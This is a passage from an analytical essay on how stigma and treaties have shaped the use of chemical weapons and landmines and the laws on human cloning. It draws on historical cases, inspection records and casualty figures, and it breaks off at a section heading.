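Marshall's comparison with flamethrowers echoed an argument Haldane (1925) had made twenty years earlier in *Callinicus*. Haldane had been wounded by a bomb and buried alive in the war, and had been asphyxiated until he lost consciousness several times in peacetime. He considered a septic shell wound far worse than asphyxiation. He reported that mustard gas, which the Germans introduced in 1917, caused 150,000 casualties in the British army, of whom fewer than 4,000 died and about 700 became permanently unfit. That is roughly one death for every 40 casualties, whereas shells killed one man for every three they put out of action.

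Haldane applied the same reasoning to cities. In March 1918 the Germans fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into about twenty square miles near Cambrai, roughly the area of central London, causing 4,500 casualties and 50 deaths. He thought a similar attack on London might cause ten times as many casualties if its residents had masks, but that the same number of high-explosive shells would damage almost every house and kill tens of thousands of people.

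Haldane's book had a hostile reception. The Spectator's *Chemical Warfare* (1925) called it "a gruesome book", and *The Times* observed that his conclusion ran counter to current opinion, including among people who claimed to know the subject (*Modern Warfare*, April 1925). Senator David Reed took Haldane's side in the American debate on the Geneva Protocol, complaining that the protocol would oblige the army to blow up or bayonet men whom it could have blinded for an hour and disarmed. The Senate did not approve the protocol until the 1970s.

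Haldane's figures are less favourable to gas than they look. The low death rate from mustard gas came after armies had learned to protect themselves. Earlier in the war, when masks were poor or missing, chlorine and phosgene clouds injured at least 20,000 British soldiers. At least a quarter of them died, many after struggling for breath for days. Haldane also reports that tired soldiers on both sides deliberately touched contaminated earth to get sent to hospital, which adds mild cases to the total and lowers the death rate.

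The comparison also assumes that gas replaces shells, but armies mostly used the two together. They fired mustard gas at defenders in the days before an attack to weaken them, and the Germans hoped that irritant smoke would make men tear off their masks and breathe a more harmful gas. When gas is added to a bombardment, its victims add to those of the shells. Haldane expected gas to shorten wars, which would have changed the comparison, but the First World War gives little evidence for that.

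Later science also weakened Haldane's case. He thought it unlikely that chemists would find a much deadlier vapour that could get past a good mask. Good masks stop most nerve agents, but these agents can kill an unprotected person within minutes, and some kill through the skin. Haldane also reported that the cancers people had predicted among mustard gas victims had not appeared. Seven years was too short to tell, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer now lists mustard gas as a cause of cancer in humans.

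His argument is strongest for tear gas. In the Argonne in 1915, German troops drenched French trenches with it and captured about 2,400 men, almost all unwounded but temporarily blind. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 would forbid that attack because it bans riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, though it allows police to use them. Soldiers therefore may not use tear gas on a trench that they are allowed to shell.

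A ban on tear gas in war can make sense even though guns are deadlier. Soldiers under a gas attack can't easily tell what kind of gas it is, and they may answer with something lethal. "No gas" is also a simpler limit than any list of permitted gases. And tear gas in war often makes other weapons deadlier by driving people out of shelter. That was one way American forces used it in Vietnam, while denying that it counted as chemical warfare. The stigma may have ruled out some bloodless captures like the one in the Argonne, but probably not many, because armies have usually wanted tear gas in addition to their guns.

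The answer is less clear for the Pacific. American troops cleared caves with flamethrowers and explosives, and in March 1945 American bombers firebombed Tokyo, killing around 100,000 people in one night. Using gas only on isolated garrisons, as Marshall proposed, could hardly have been crueller than burning them out. But it might also have led to gas attacks on Japanese cities, in which case the stigma prevented something worse than the fire and explosives used instead.

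The exemption for police also creates dangers. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating chemical into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and the gas killed at least 125 of the hostages. The E-International Relations article warns that governments may develop more such chemicals for police work and later use them in wars they describe as counter-terrorism. It adds that a taboo strong enough to need no justification discourages people from discussing borderline cases.

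### From Iraq to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and against its own Kurdish population in 1988. It did not admit using them until the last year of the war with Iran, and even then it professed support for the general rule against them. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* notes that the Reagan administration played down the attacks. When an American-led coalition attacked Iraq in 1991, military planners expected Iraq to use gas from the first hours, but it did not. The coalition had masks and nuclear weapons, whereas the people Iraq had gassed earlier were poorly protected and could do little to retaliate.

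Ethiopia, China, Iran and the Kurds were all outside the rich industrial world, and all were badly equipped to defend themselves or retaliate. This makes it hard to tell whether Price's hierarchy of civilised and uncivilised nations or plain deterrence better explains why they were attacked. The hierarchy explains other governments' indifference better than it explains the choice of victim. In 1936 Britain heard a rumour that the combatants in Spain might use gas and sent diplomats to warn them against it, but governments ignored reports of Japanese gas attacks in China.

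Price sees the Convention as a response to Iraq's attacks. It banned production and possession and set up a system of inspection. Each member declares its weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations, watch the destruction and visit civilian plants that handle dangerous chemicals. A member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons. By then, member states had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes in total.

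### The dispute over Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The American government estimated that about 1,400 people died. President Obama, who had earlier called chemical weapons a "red line", threatened to bomb the Syrian government. Russia then brokered a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared arsenal.

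That October, Price argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo. Both sides denied responsibility, which they would have had no reason to do if using gas were acceptable. Other governments reacted far more strongly than they had to Iraq's chemical attacks, and none seemed eager to follow Syria's example. Price doubted that dying from gas is worse than dying from other weapons, and he admitted that the taboo helps make "conventional" weapons look normal. He still thought it worth keeping because about 100,000 people had already died in the war without any country considering intervention, and in his view gas at least provoked a response.

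Bentley (2016), in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, disagrees on both counts, arguing that political leaders used the taboo for their own ends and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. One of her objections is that the taboo falsely ranks suffering caused by gas above suffering caused by bullets and bombs. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter similarly worried that the reaction to gas might make other atrocities more permissible, but she agreed with Price that this needed evidence.

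Neither side can know what governments would have done if they had cared less about gas. Price is right that critics must show that governments would have done more for Syrian civilians, and the two years before Ghouta suggest that they would not have. But Bentley's complaint is plausible, because other governments needed Bashar al-Assad's government to hand over its chemical weapons, which gave them a reason to deal with it while it went on killing people by other means.

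Price's use of denials as evidence makes his claim hard to disprove, because both obedience and denied violations then count as signs of a strong norm. Denials are good evidence that the stigma survives, but safety depends on whether the attacks stopped, and they did not. Reports of chlorine bombs began in 2014. In 2016 investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for at least three attacks and Islamic State for one, while Russia used its veto to protect Syria from punishment. Sarin killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In an essay for Good Authority that month, Price conceded that the failure to punish the chlorine attacks had probably encouraged Assad. He also maintained that the 2013 deal had removed far more of the arsenal than bombing could have, which is probably true and is the best evidence that the stigma saved lives in Syria.

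### What inspection added

The deal did not remove all of Syria's chemical weapons. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has been working with inspectors to destroy weapons that the old one never declared, according to the Syrian state news agency (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026). In July 2026 the OPCW restored the voting rights that Syria had lost in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September it had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). For more than a decade, inspectors had been unable to account for weapons that a hostile government wanted to hide. Stigma probably gave Assad another reason to hide them, since declaring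 them would have meant admitting that he had lied.

In Ukraine the dispute is mostly about tear gas. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that CS, a common riot-control agent, had been used there. A Ukrainian investigation, conducted with OPCW help, has since blamed Russian troops (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). The 79-page report covers a single attack in September 2024, while Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases (Ukrainian news agency UNN, 2026). The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, but Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Russia accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in January and April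 2026 (Aleshin, for the Russian state outlet Vesti, 2026).

Both governments still treat the accusation as damaging, which fits Price's view of the taboo. But in November 2026, more than thirty countries and the European Union were still urging Russia to stop (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia*, 2026). Identifying a chemical is much easier than establishing who released it, and neither finding can make a powerful country stop.

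Stigma seems to have helped limit the use of chemical weapons, and inspection seems to have helped reduce stockpiles. Under the Geneva Protocol, which had no inspectors, gas warfare stayed rare, but the American and Soviet stockpiles grew to tens of thousands of tonnes each. The threat of retaliation and doubts about the weapons' usefulness also restrained use in those decades but, like stigma, did little to limit possession. The stockpiles shrank only around the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers had less need of them and agreed to let others inspect them.

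Biological weapons offer a rough comparison. They are at least as stigmatized as chemical weapons, and a 1972 treaty banned them completely but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Disgust may have helped persuade governments to sign both this treaty and the one banning chemical weapons, but only the chemical weapons treaty allowed inspectors to count what the signatories destroyed.

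## Treaty monitoring and the ban on landmines

Like the treaty on biological weapons, the 1997 Ottawa convention on anti-personnel landmines has no inspectors. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which had demanded the ban, took on checking whether governments obeyed it and has published a report every year since 1999. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) acknowledges that it is not a formal inspection regime and relies on publicly available information. Campaigners who monitor their own treaty may want to show that it works, but they also need bad news to keep donors and governments interested, so they could be biased in either direction.

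### Going around the consensus rule

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992, among them Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British charity that clears minefields. In the mid-1990s governments discussed mines at a UN conference on conventional weapons, where any government could block a decision. The talks produced only modest limits, because the states that used mines most would not accept more, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

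In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and ended the meeting by inviting them to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. A group of small and medium-sized states then drafted the treaty with the campaigners' help. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points, so no single country had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep anti-personnel mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other delegations refused, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States.

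Negotiating without the consensus rule produced a strict treaty quickly, but many of the countries whose mines mattered most, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas, have still not joined. Diplomats took more than a decade to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus, but the convention bound the two largest owners of chemical weapons and let inspectors into their factories.

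In 1996 the UN conference agreed on rules intended to make mines safer. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct within 30 days, with no more than one in ten failing to do so. They also needed a backup, usually a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. Armies could keep laying ordinary mines by hand if they fenced and guarded the minefield.

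Campaigners rejected an exception for self-destructing mines because a child could set one off as easily as a soldier during the weeks when it was live. They also doubted that poor countries would give up cheap mines while rich ones kept expensive models. An exception would have made cheating harder to detect, since no one can tell from a wound whether the mine had a timer. Price, the historian of the taboo on gas, argued in 1998 that campaigners had deliberately extended that taboo to mines by presenting both as indiscriminate. The comparison was most persuasive if campaigners treated all mines as unacceptable.

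### Stockpiles, producers and minefields

By 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Some of these mines were old, and their owners might never have laid them. But an army that has destroyed its mines must buy or build new ones before it can use mines again, which takes money, time and usually a public decision. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines, in 2008 and 2010, and never finished.

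More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. The Monitor now lists 12 as producers because they have not renounced production, but thinks only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are actively making or developing them. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped making them without joining the treaty. Governments had largely stopped selling mines to each other by the time the treaty took effect. The United States suspended exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty and in the same month that campaigners founded the ICBL, so neither the treaty nor the ICBL can explain that decision.

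Clearance has been slower. Global Rift reports that 99 countries had mined land in 1999 and 57 in 2024. It also reports that 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of, including Croatia, which finished in March 2026. According to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), at least 65 states and other areas had known or suspected mines in 2025. Part of the apparent rise may come from counting suspected areas. Members had hoped to finish clearance everywhere by 2025, but that year 26 of the 32 members with clearance deadlines had been clearing mines for two decades or more.

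Campaigners exaggerated how many mines there were. When the ICBL won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, the prize committee wrote that there were probably more than 100 million in the ground. The UN had estimated that Mozambique had about two million, but deminers had found fewer than 300,000 by the time the country declared itself clear in 2015. People also avoid a lot of land that has no mines. Treaty members released 1,115 square kilometres as safe in 2024, 80% of it after interviews and other checks, without sending in deminers.

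Exaggeration seems to have done less damage here than in the other cases, because people usually responded to fear of mines by paying for surveys and clearance. Governments and donors spent $1.07 billion on clearance, education and help for victims in 2024. Stigma can drive skilled people out of a field, but this stigma attached to the weapon, not the people who handle it, and made demining a respected job.

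### Restraint outside the treaty

Support for the ban has grown even among countries that have not joined the treaty. In 1997, 142 governments voted for the annual UN resolution promoting it and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted for it, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. But governments can vote for the resolution without giving up mines. Myanmar has supported it since 2022 while its army has laid more mines.

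Actual use is better evidence. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, the Monitor found new use by only four of the 31 governments outside the treaty: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. The United States fought long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001 but used anti-personnel mines only once, in 2002. Stigma may have restrained it, but its forces were also mobile, and minefields would have got in their way. When India and Pakistan came close to war in 2001, they mined their border heavily. Non-members may have held back mainly because few of them were defending a fixed front against another army.

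Accusations of mine use still matter to governments, and the lack of inspectors makes them hard to settle. In July 2025, Thailand said that troops from Cambodia, a fellow treaty member, had recently laid mines that injured Thai soldiers on the border. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, but a British specialist who examined photographs thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Four days of fighting followed one of the explosions. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the latest Monitor report attributes the mines only to "unconfirmed actors".

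### Counting the casualties

MAG has credited the ban with reducing casualties from 25,000 a year to under 1,000 in 2012, a fall of 96%, but the Monitor's reports show a fall of about 60%, from about 9,000 casualties in 1999 to 3,628 in 2012. Deaths alone came to 1,066 in 2012. Aid agencies produced the 25,000 figure in the mid-1990s by extrapolating from the hospitals and regions they knew, whereas the Monitor counts only recorded casualties. Early records missed more people than later ones, so the true fall was probably larger than 60%, but nobody knows by how much.

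The fall did not last either. The Monitor recorded more than 8,600 casualties for 2016. Its total for 1999 to 2024, as quoted by Common Dreams, is 165,724, or about 6,400 a year. The 6,279 casualties of 2024 were therefore close to average, and the 2012 count was unusually low.

The total for 2025 was at least 6,929, the highest since 2020. Two countries outside the treaty accounted for half of it:

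| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 | −138 |
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 | +587 |
| Everywhere else | 3,235 | 3,436 | +201 |
| Total | 6,279 | 6,929 | +650 |

Syria accounts for about 90% of the net increase in casualties. Casualties rose there because many civilians returned home after Assad fell in December 2024, to land full of mines and unexploded shells. They would probably have risen even if nobody had laid a mine in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the year's total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That is reasonable for Myanmar, where the army and its opponents are both laying mines, but it doesn't explain most of the rise.

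Reporting can change the casualty figures as much as events do. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) gave a preliminary count of 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. By November the count was 1,891. The difference of 1,146 is larger than the increase in the global total from 2024 to 2025, so small year-to-year changes mean little.

The totals also include weapons that the treaty does not cover. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the recorded casualties, about a quarter, and improvised mines caused 2,077. The remaining 2,662 involved anti-vehicle mines, unexploded bombs and shells, the remains of cluster munitions, and unidentified devices. The treaty bans improvised mines that a victim sets off, but rebels and other armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, lay most of them. The number of casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines is the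 best guide to whether governments are respecting the ban, though some of those mines date from old wars. That number tripled between 2020 and 2024, reaching its highest level since 2011.

Wars probably explain most of the large swings in casualties. Peace in Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique would have reduced casualties even without a treaty, and the wars in Syria, Yemen and Myanmar raised them despite it. The campaign can most plausibly claim credit for the part of the fall that came from clearance, because the treaty set deadlines and attracted donors. According to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), deminers destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. Those mines can no longer injure anyone, although some donors would have funded clearance without a ban.

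### Who joins, and whether joining matters

Comparing members with non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect, because states that have little need for mines have less reason to stay out. Tonga and the Marshall Islands, for example, joined in 2025 but were never likely to lay minefields.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 100 states each have a 5% chance of using mines over the next decade, and 50 threatened states each have a 40% chance. If 90 of the first group and ten of the second join a treaty that changes nobody's behaviour, we would expect 8.5% of members to use mines, compared with 33% of non-members. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the treaty had cut mine use by about three-quarters.

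Members that had a use for mines are more informative cases. Finland planned to defend its long border with Russia partly with mines. It did not join until 2012, but it then destroyed about a million of them. Few members' armed forces have broken the ban, even in countries at war, though Yemen admitted in 2013 that its troops had done so in 2011. These cases suggest that membership had some effect on states that valued mines.

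In civil wars, each side's decision to give up mines depends partly on the other's, because a side that gives them up alone may put its soldiers at a disadvantage. Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has invited armed groups to sign a separate pledge against mines. Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues (2018), in *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors*, model these choices as a game between a government and its opponents and test the model on data from civil wars. They find that the two sides' commitments are linked, so estimates of the treaty's effect based only on when governments joined will be wrong. In Sudan, for example, the main southern rebel movement signed the pledge in 2001 and the government ratified the treaty in 2003.

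Evidence from rebel groups that sign also has a selection problem, because those groups may already be tired of mines or close to a peace deal. Fazal and Konaev (2019), in *Homelands versus Minelands*, find that separatist groups are more likely to sign than other rebels. Separatists want other governments to accept them as a future state, so they have a reputation to protect. Jihadist groups in the Sahel have no such ambition, and researchers attribute many recent casualties from improvised mines there to them. Stigma seems to influence only rebels who want recognition.

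### Safer mines and other substitutes

Military planners value anti-personnel mines because the mines slow infantry, steer attackers towards defended ground and stop them from removing anti-tank mines by hand. Artillery can also scatter self-destructing mines within minutes to close a gap, and once these mines have expired, the defender's troops can advance and civilians can return.

On paper they are far less dangerous to civilians. Suppose that an ordinary mine stays live for 20 years, or 7,300 days. If a self-destructing mine only just meets the 1996 standard, 90% of such mines last 30 days, 9.9% last 120 days and 0.1% last the full 20 years. The average is

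0.9 × 30 + 0.099 × 120 + 0.001 × 7,300 ≈ 46 days

One ordinary mine therefore poses as much long-term danger as about 160 mines of this kind, so an exemption's effect on the number of ordinary mines matters more than the danger from the safer mines themselves. An exemption could have prevented a great deal of harm if it had persuaded the United States, Russia and China to join the treaty and scrap their ordinary mines. But if it had given other armies an excuse to keep ordinary mines, even a small number of those would have outweighed the benefit.

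The 1996 rules give some idea of what regulation short of a ban could achieve. Russia accepted them and has since contaminated large parts of Ukraine, partly with blast mines that have no self-destruct mechanism. India also accepted them and has ordered 700,000 new blast mines. This supports the campaigners' doubts about partial rules, but the stricter treaty, which neither country joined, did not stop them either.

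Campaigners also question whether safer mines work as well in war as on a test range. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The makers expected roughly one in 10,000 to fail, or about a dozen in all. Congress's investigative arm reported in 2002 that a contractor had found well over a thousand unexploded ones in a single sector of Kuwait. Many probably had dead batteries and could no longer go off as designed, but deminers have to treat every one as live. Even if mines met the 1996 standard, a field of 10,000 could leave 1,000 to remove.

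Some manufacturers have claimed that electronics can enable a mine to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The Russian designers of the POM-3, which detects footsteps through the ground, made this claim in 2015. Russia has since used the mine in Ukraine, where civilians and deminers have to assume that it will explode if anyone walks up to it.

The treaty allows several alternatives to antipersonnel mines. A soldier may fire a directional mine, such as the American Claymore, by remote control after seeing the target, but may not attach a tripwire to it. Requiring someone to keep watch makes the weapon more discriminating, but using it takes more labor. Anti-vehicle mines are legal even if they remain live for decades, and a bus or tractor can set one off. In 2004 the United States, still outside the treaty, decided to give up long-lived antipersonnel and anti-vehicle mines by 2010 and keep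 only self-destructing ones. Its policy on anti-vehicle mines was therefore stricter than the treaty. A ban on one category of weapon can leave a more dangerous weapon legal, as when the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of tear gas in war but not guns.

Cluster munitions could be the worst substitute for landmines. They scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like landmines. Armies had used cluster munitions for decades before 1997, and there is little sign that the mine ban increased their use. The stigma seems to have spread to them. MAG describes the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions as inspired by the Ottawa convention. Lithuania left the 2008 treaty in March 2025, a few months before it gave notice that it would leave the mine ban.

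### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The first members to leave the Ottawa convention all border Russia. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in March 2025, saying that the threat had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed in April. Withdrawal took effect for the three Baltic states on 27 December 2025, for Finland on 10 January 2026 and for Poland on 20 February. Lebanon joined in the meantime, and the treaty now has 162 members.

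Several of their armies had recently advised that they did not need mines. Latvia's forces reviewed the question in January 2024 and recommended staying in the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines were only a minor addition to other obstacles, did little against mechanised infantry, and would take many soldiers to guard in peacetime. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no need to withdraw at the time. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not regard anti-personnel mines as critical.

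The ICBL takes these assessments as evidence that the withdrawals were unnecessary. The assessments do weaken the military case for withdrawing, but the commanders were judging whether their countries could manage without mines. A government that has become more worried about invasion may want the option of using them anyway. It may also want to show Russia and its own voters that it will fight. Finland's prime minister said that the country faced no immediate military threat and that leaving the treaty would let it prepare for changes more flexibly.

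The ban was not strictly a taboo for these five governments, because they openly discussed breaking with it and weighed the advantages. Only months earlier, in October 2024, Finland had joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment. All five had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. They faced few consequences for changing course. At least 22 members expressed concern, but the ICBL itself calls the public reaction of other members and institutions "relatively muted".

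The stigma still slowed the governments that left the treaty. Each needed a parliamentary vote and six months' notice, and those without stocks of mines must find suppliers. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they intend to produce mines, so it will soon be clearer whether leaving was a precaution or the start of a large build-up.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends. Instead, it told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. In its draft law, Ukraine argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from some treaties. The ICBL replies that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", permits no reservations and was meant for war. This legal argument is convincing, since delegates at Oslo had considered and refused a wartime exit. But as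 a policy, it would hold Ukraine to a ban that Russia never accepted. Some military analysts think mines could help slow Russian advances, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025).

Ukraine's conduct before the suspension resembles the denials that Price described for gas. Human Rights Watch found that rockets had scattered mines around the Russian-held city of Izium in 2022, causing at least 11 civilian casualties, and the evidence pointed to Ukrainian forces. Ukraine opened an investigation but has not reported the result. In April 2025 it declared that it did not produce anti-personnel mines, while Ukrainian volunteers were raising money online to print parts for 10,000 of them. One group advertised that its mines had no self-destruct mechanism. Ukraine was still concealing or denying its use of mines three years into a war for its survival, which suggests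 that the stigma had some influence on it. But because Ukraine did not acknowledge the mines, nobody supervised their safety.

American policy has changed with almost every president. Barack Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, contradicting his own policy and the 1992 freeze on exports. Officials stressed that the mines' batteries would run down within two weeks, so they still felt a need to justify the decision on safety grounds. In December 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cancelled Biden's restrictions. He needed only a memo because the United States never joined the treaty, whereas Finland needed an act of parliament and six months' notice to leave it.

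## Laws and research records on human cloning

Governments began outlawing human cloning before anyone had managed it, whereas armies used gas and mines for years before most governments renounced them. The debate over human cloning began before the laws. According to the Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning*, the biologist James Watson and the bioethicist Leon Kass both published arguments against human cloning in the early 1970s, and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg published one in favour. By then, scientists had cloned frogs, with limited success.

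To clone an animal, a scientist removes the nucleus from an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a donor's body cell, such as a skin cell. This nucleus contains nearly all of the donor's DNA. An electric pulse or a chemical then starts the egg dividing. After five or six days, if all goes well, the embryo is a hollow ball of cells called a blastocyst. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer the embryo to a womb, where it might grow into a child who would in effect be the donor's much younger twin. In research cloning, a scientist takes cells from inside the embryo, which destroys it, and grows them into embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Because the stem cells match the donor, doctors hoped to use them to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject.

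### Dolly and the argument from repugnance

News of Dolly the sheep broke in February 1997, and within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. In June his bioethics commission concluded that trying to clone a person was morally unacceptable "at this time", mainly because of the danger to the child. Cloning had a few defenders, including the International Academy of Humanism, which issued a declaration that summer supporting cloning research for its potential benefits, as *Liberalism and Cloning* recounts.

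Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, wanted a permanent ban on human cloning. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he called repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He argued that nobody can fully explain the horror of incest or of eating human flesh, and that nobody considers the horror less justified as a result. His more ordinary reasons were that the first cloned children would be subjects of a dangerous experiment they had not agreed to, and that they would grow up being compared with the person they were copied from.

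Critics such as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum reply that people have felt just as sure of their disgust at Jews, gay men and interracial marriage. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that once repelled them. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is an awkward example for him, because it disturbed many people in the 1970s, including Kass. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov told Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times* that doctors have since used it safely some 15 million times.

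Repugnance can be a good reason to look for harm. But in 1997 there was already enough evidence of danger to justify a ban on human cloning without appealing to repugnance. A ban based on danger should end if cloning becomes safe, while one based on repugnance could continue.

### How the UN lost a binding ban

National laws differ on whether scientists may clone human embryos for research. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman but lets licensed laboratories create such embryos for study. Austria, Ireland and Italy prohibited both practices, and Germany also forbade nuclear transfer, while Israel, Singapore and Sweden were more permissive. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 to ban all human cloning, but the Senate never passed the ban, and the United States still has no federal law specifically against cloning a child.

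Before the House vote, Kass and Callahan (2001) argued that the decision on cloning mattered much more than the one on stem-cell funding, which was getting all the attention. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, called the distinction between reproductive and research cloning "sophistry" and endorsed their claim that nobody could control reproductive cloning once research cloning was permitted. This is the usual argument for a bright line, applied to laboratories. The worry is reasonable, because a clinic could transfer a cloned embryo in private. But for 25 years Britain has allowed research cloning and banned placing cloned embryos in a womb, without any known breach. This record only weakly supports the British approach, because cloning works so badly that the ban may have had nothing to prevent.

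The same disagreement prevented a UN treaty. France and Germany proposed a treaty banning reproductive cloning in 2001, and every member state accepted that aim, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. The Bush administration also pushed for a ban on research cloning, and after more than three years the members settled for a declaration with no legal force. The General Assembly's legal committee approved it in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). The full Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning* adds that 36 states were absent, so 44% of the UN's 191 members at the time voted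 for the declaration.

The UN declaration on human cloning is loosely worded. It calls on governments to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, so a government that sees no such conflict in research can say that it complies. Britain announced that the vote would make no difference to its scientists. Supporters of a total ban had given up a binding ban on cloning babies, which nobody opposed, for a statement that the countries doing the research could ignore.

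### Why there are no cloned children

Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned child. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced that it had produced one, but never supplied DNA tests to prove it. Stigma may have prevented such births, but cloning is also inefficient and dangerous, and few people want it.

The best evidence on the technical barriers comes from monkeys. In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced that they had cloned two macaques by a version of the method that produced Dolly:

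| | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Born alive | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, from an adult's cells | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques, from a fetus's cells | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Macaques, from an adult's cells | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |

The experiment showed that primates could be cloned, but its success rate was no better than Dolly's. The last row matters most for people, because copying a living adult requires adult cells. With no survivors from 42 surrogates, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7% per surrogate (the usual 95% upper limit when nothing succeeds in n trials is roughly 3/n). At that rate, about 14 women would have to serve as surrogates for each surviving child. Futurism reported in 2026 that scientists had still cloned primates only from fetal cells. Scientists have made some progress with placental defects, which kill many clones. In 2024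 a Chinese team described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. The team had given the cloned embryo placental cells from an ordinary embryo.

Cloned calves and lambs often die around birth, and some grow so large in the womb that they endanger the mother. Breeders accept those losses, and companies sell cloned dogs, cats and horses. Cloning is the only way to copy a dead dog, but a couple who want a child can use IVF, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption.

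These reasons probably explain most of the absence of cloned children. The stigma and the laws may have mattered most in the early 2000s, when the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori was publicly promising to clone babies for infertile couples. Clinics with the skill to try would have risked their reputations and licences. If cloning had been unproven but not disgraceful, a few might have tried it, causing many failed pregnancies and perhaps some badly ill children. Since the families had other options, they lost very little by avoiding that harm, so the stigma easily passes the accounting rule set out earlier.

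A new kind of demand for human cloning may be emerging. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the founder of R3 Bio, an American start-up, had pitched the idea of growing brainless human clones as replacement bodies. According to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*, the magazine cited a 2023 letter to stakeholders in which the founder discussed "body replacement cloning". The company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", and later said that it worked only with microscopic structures in cell culture. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) mocked the later statement for not addressing whether the coverage was accurate. As with gas, such denials are evidence only that the stigma survives.

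### The cost to stem-cell research

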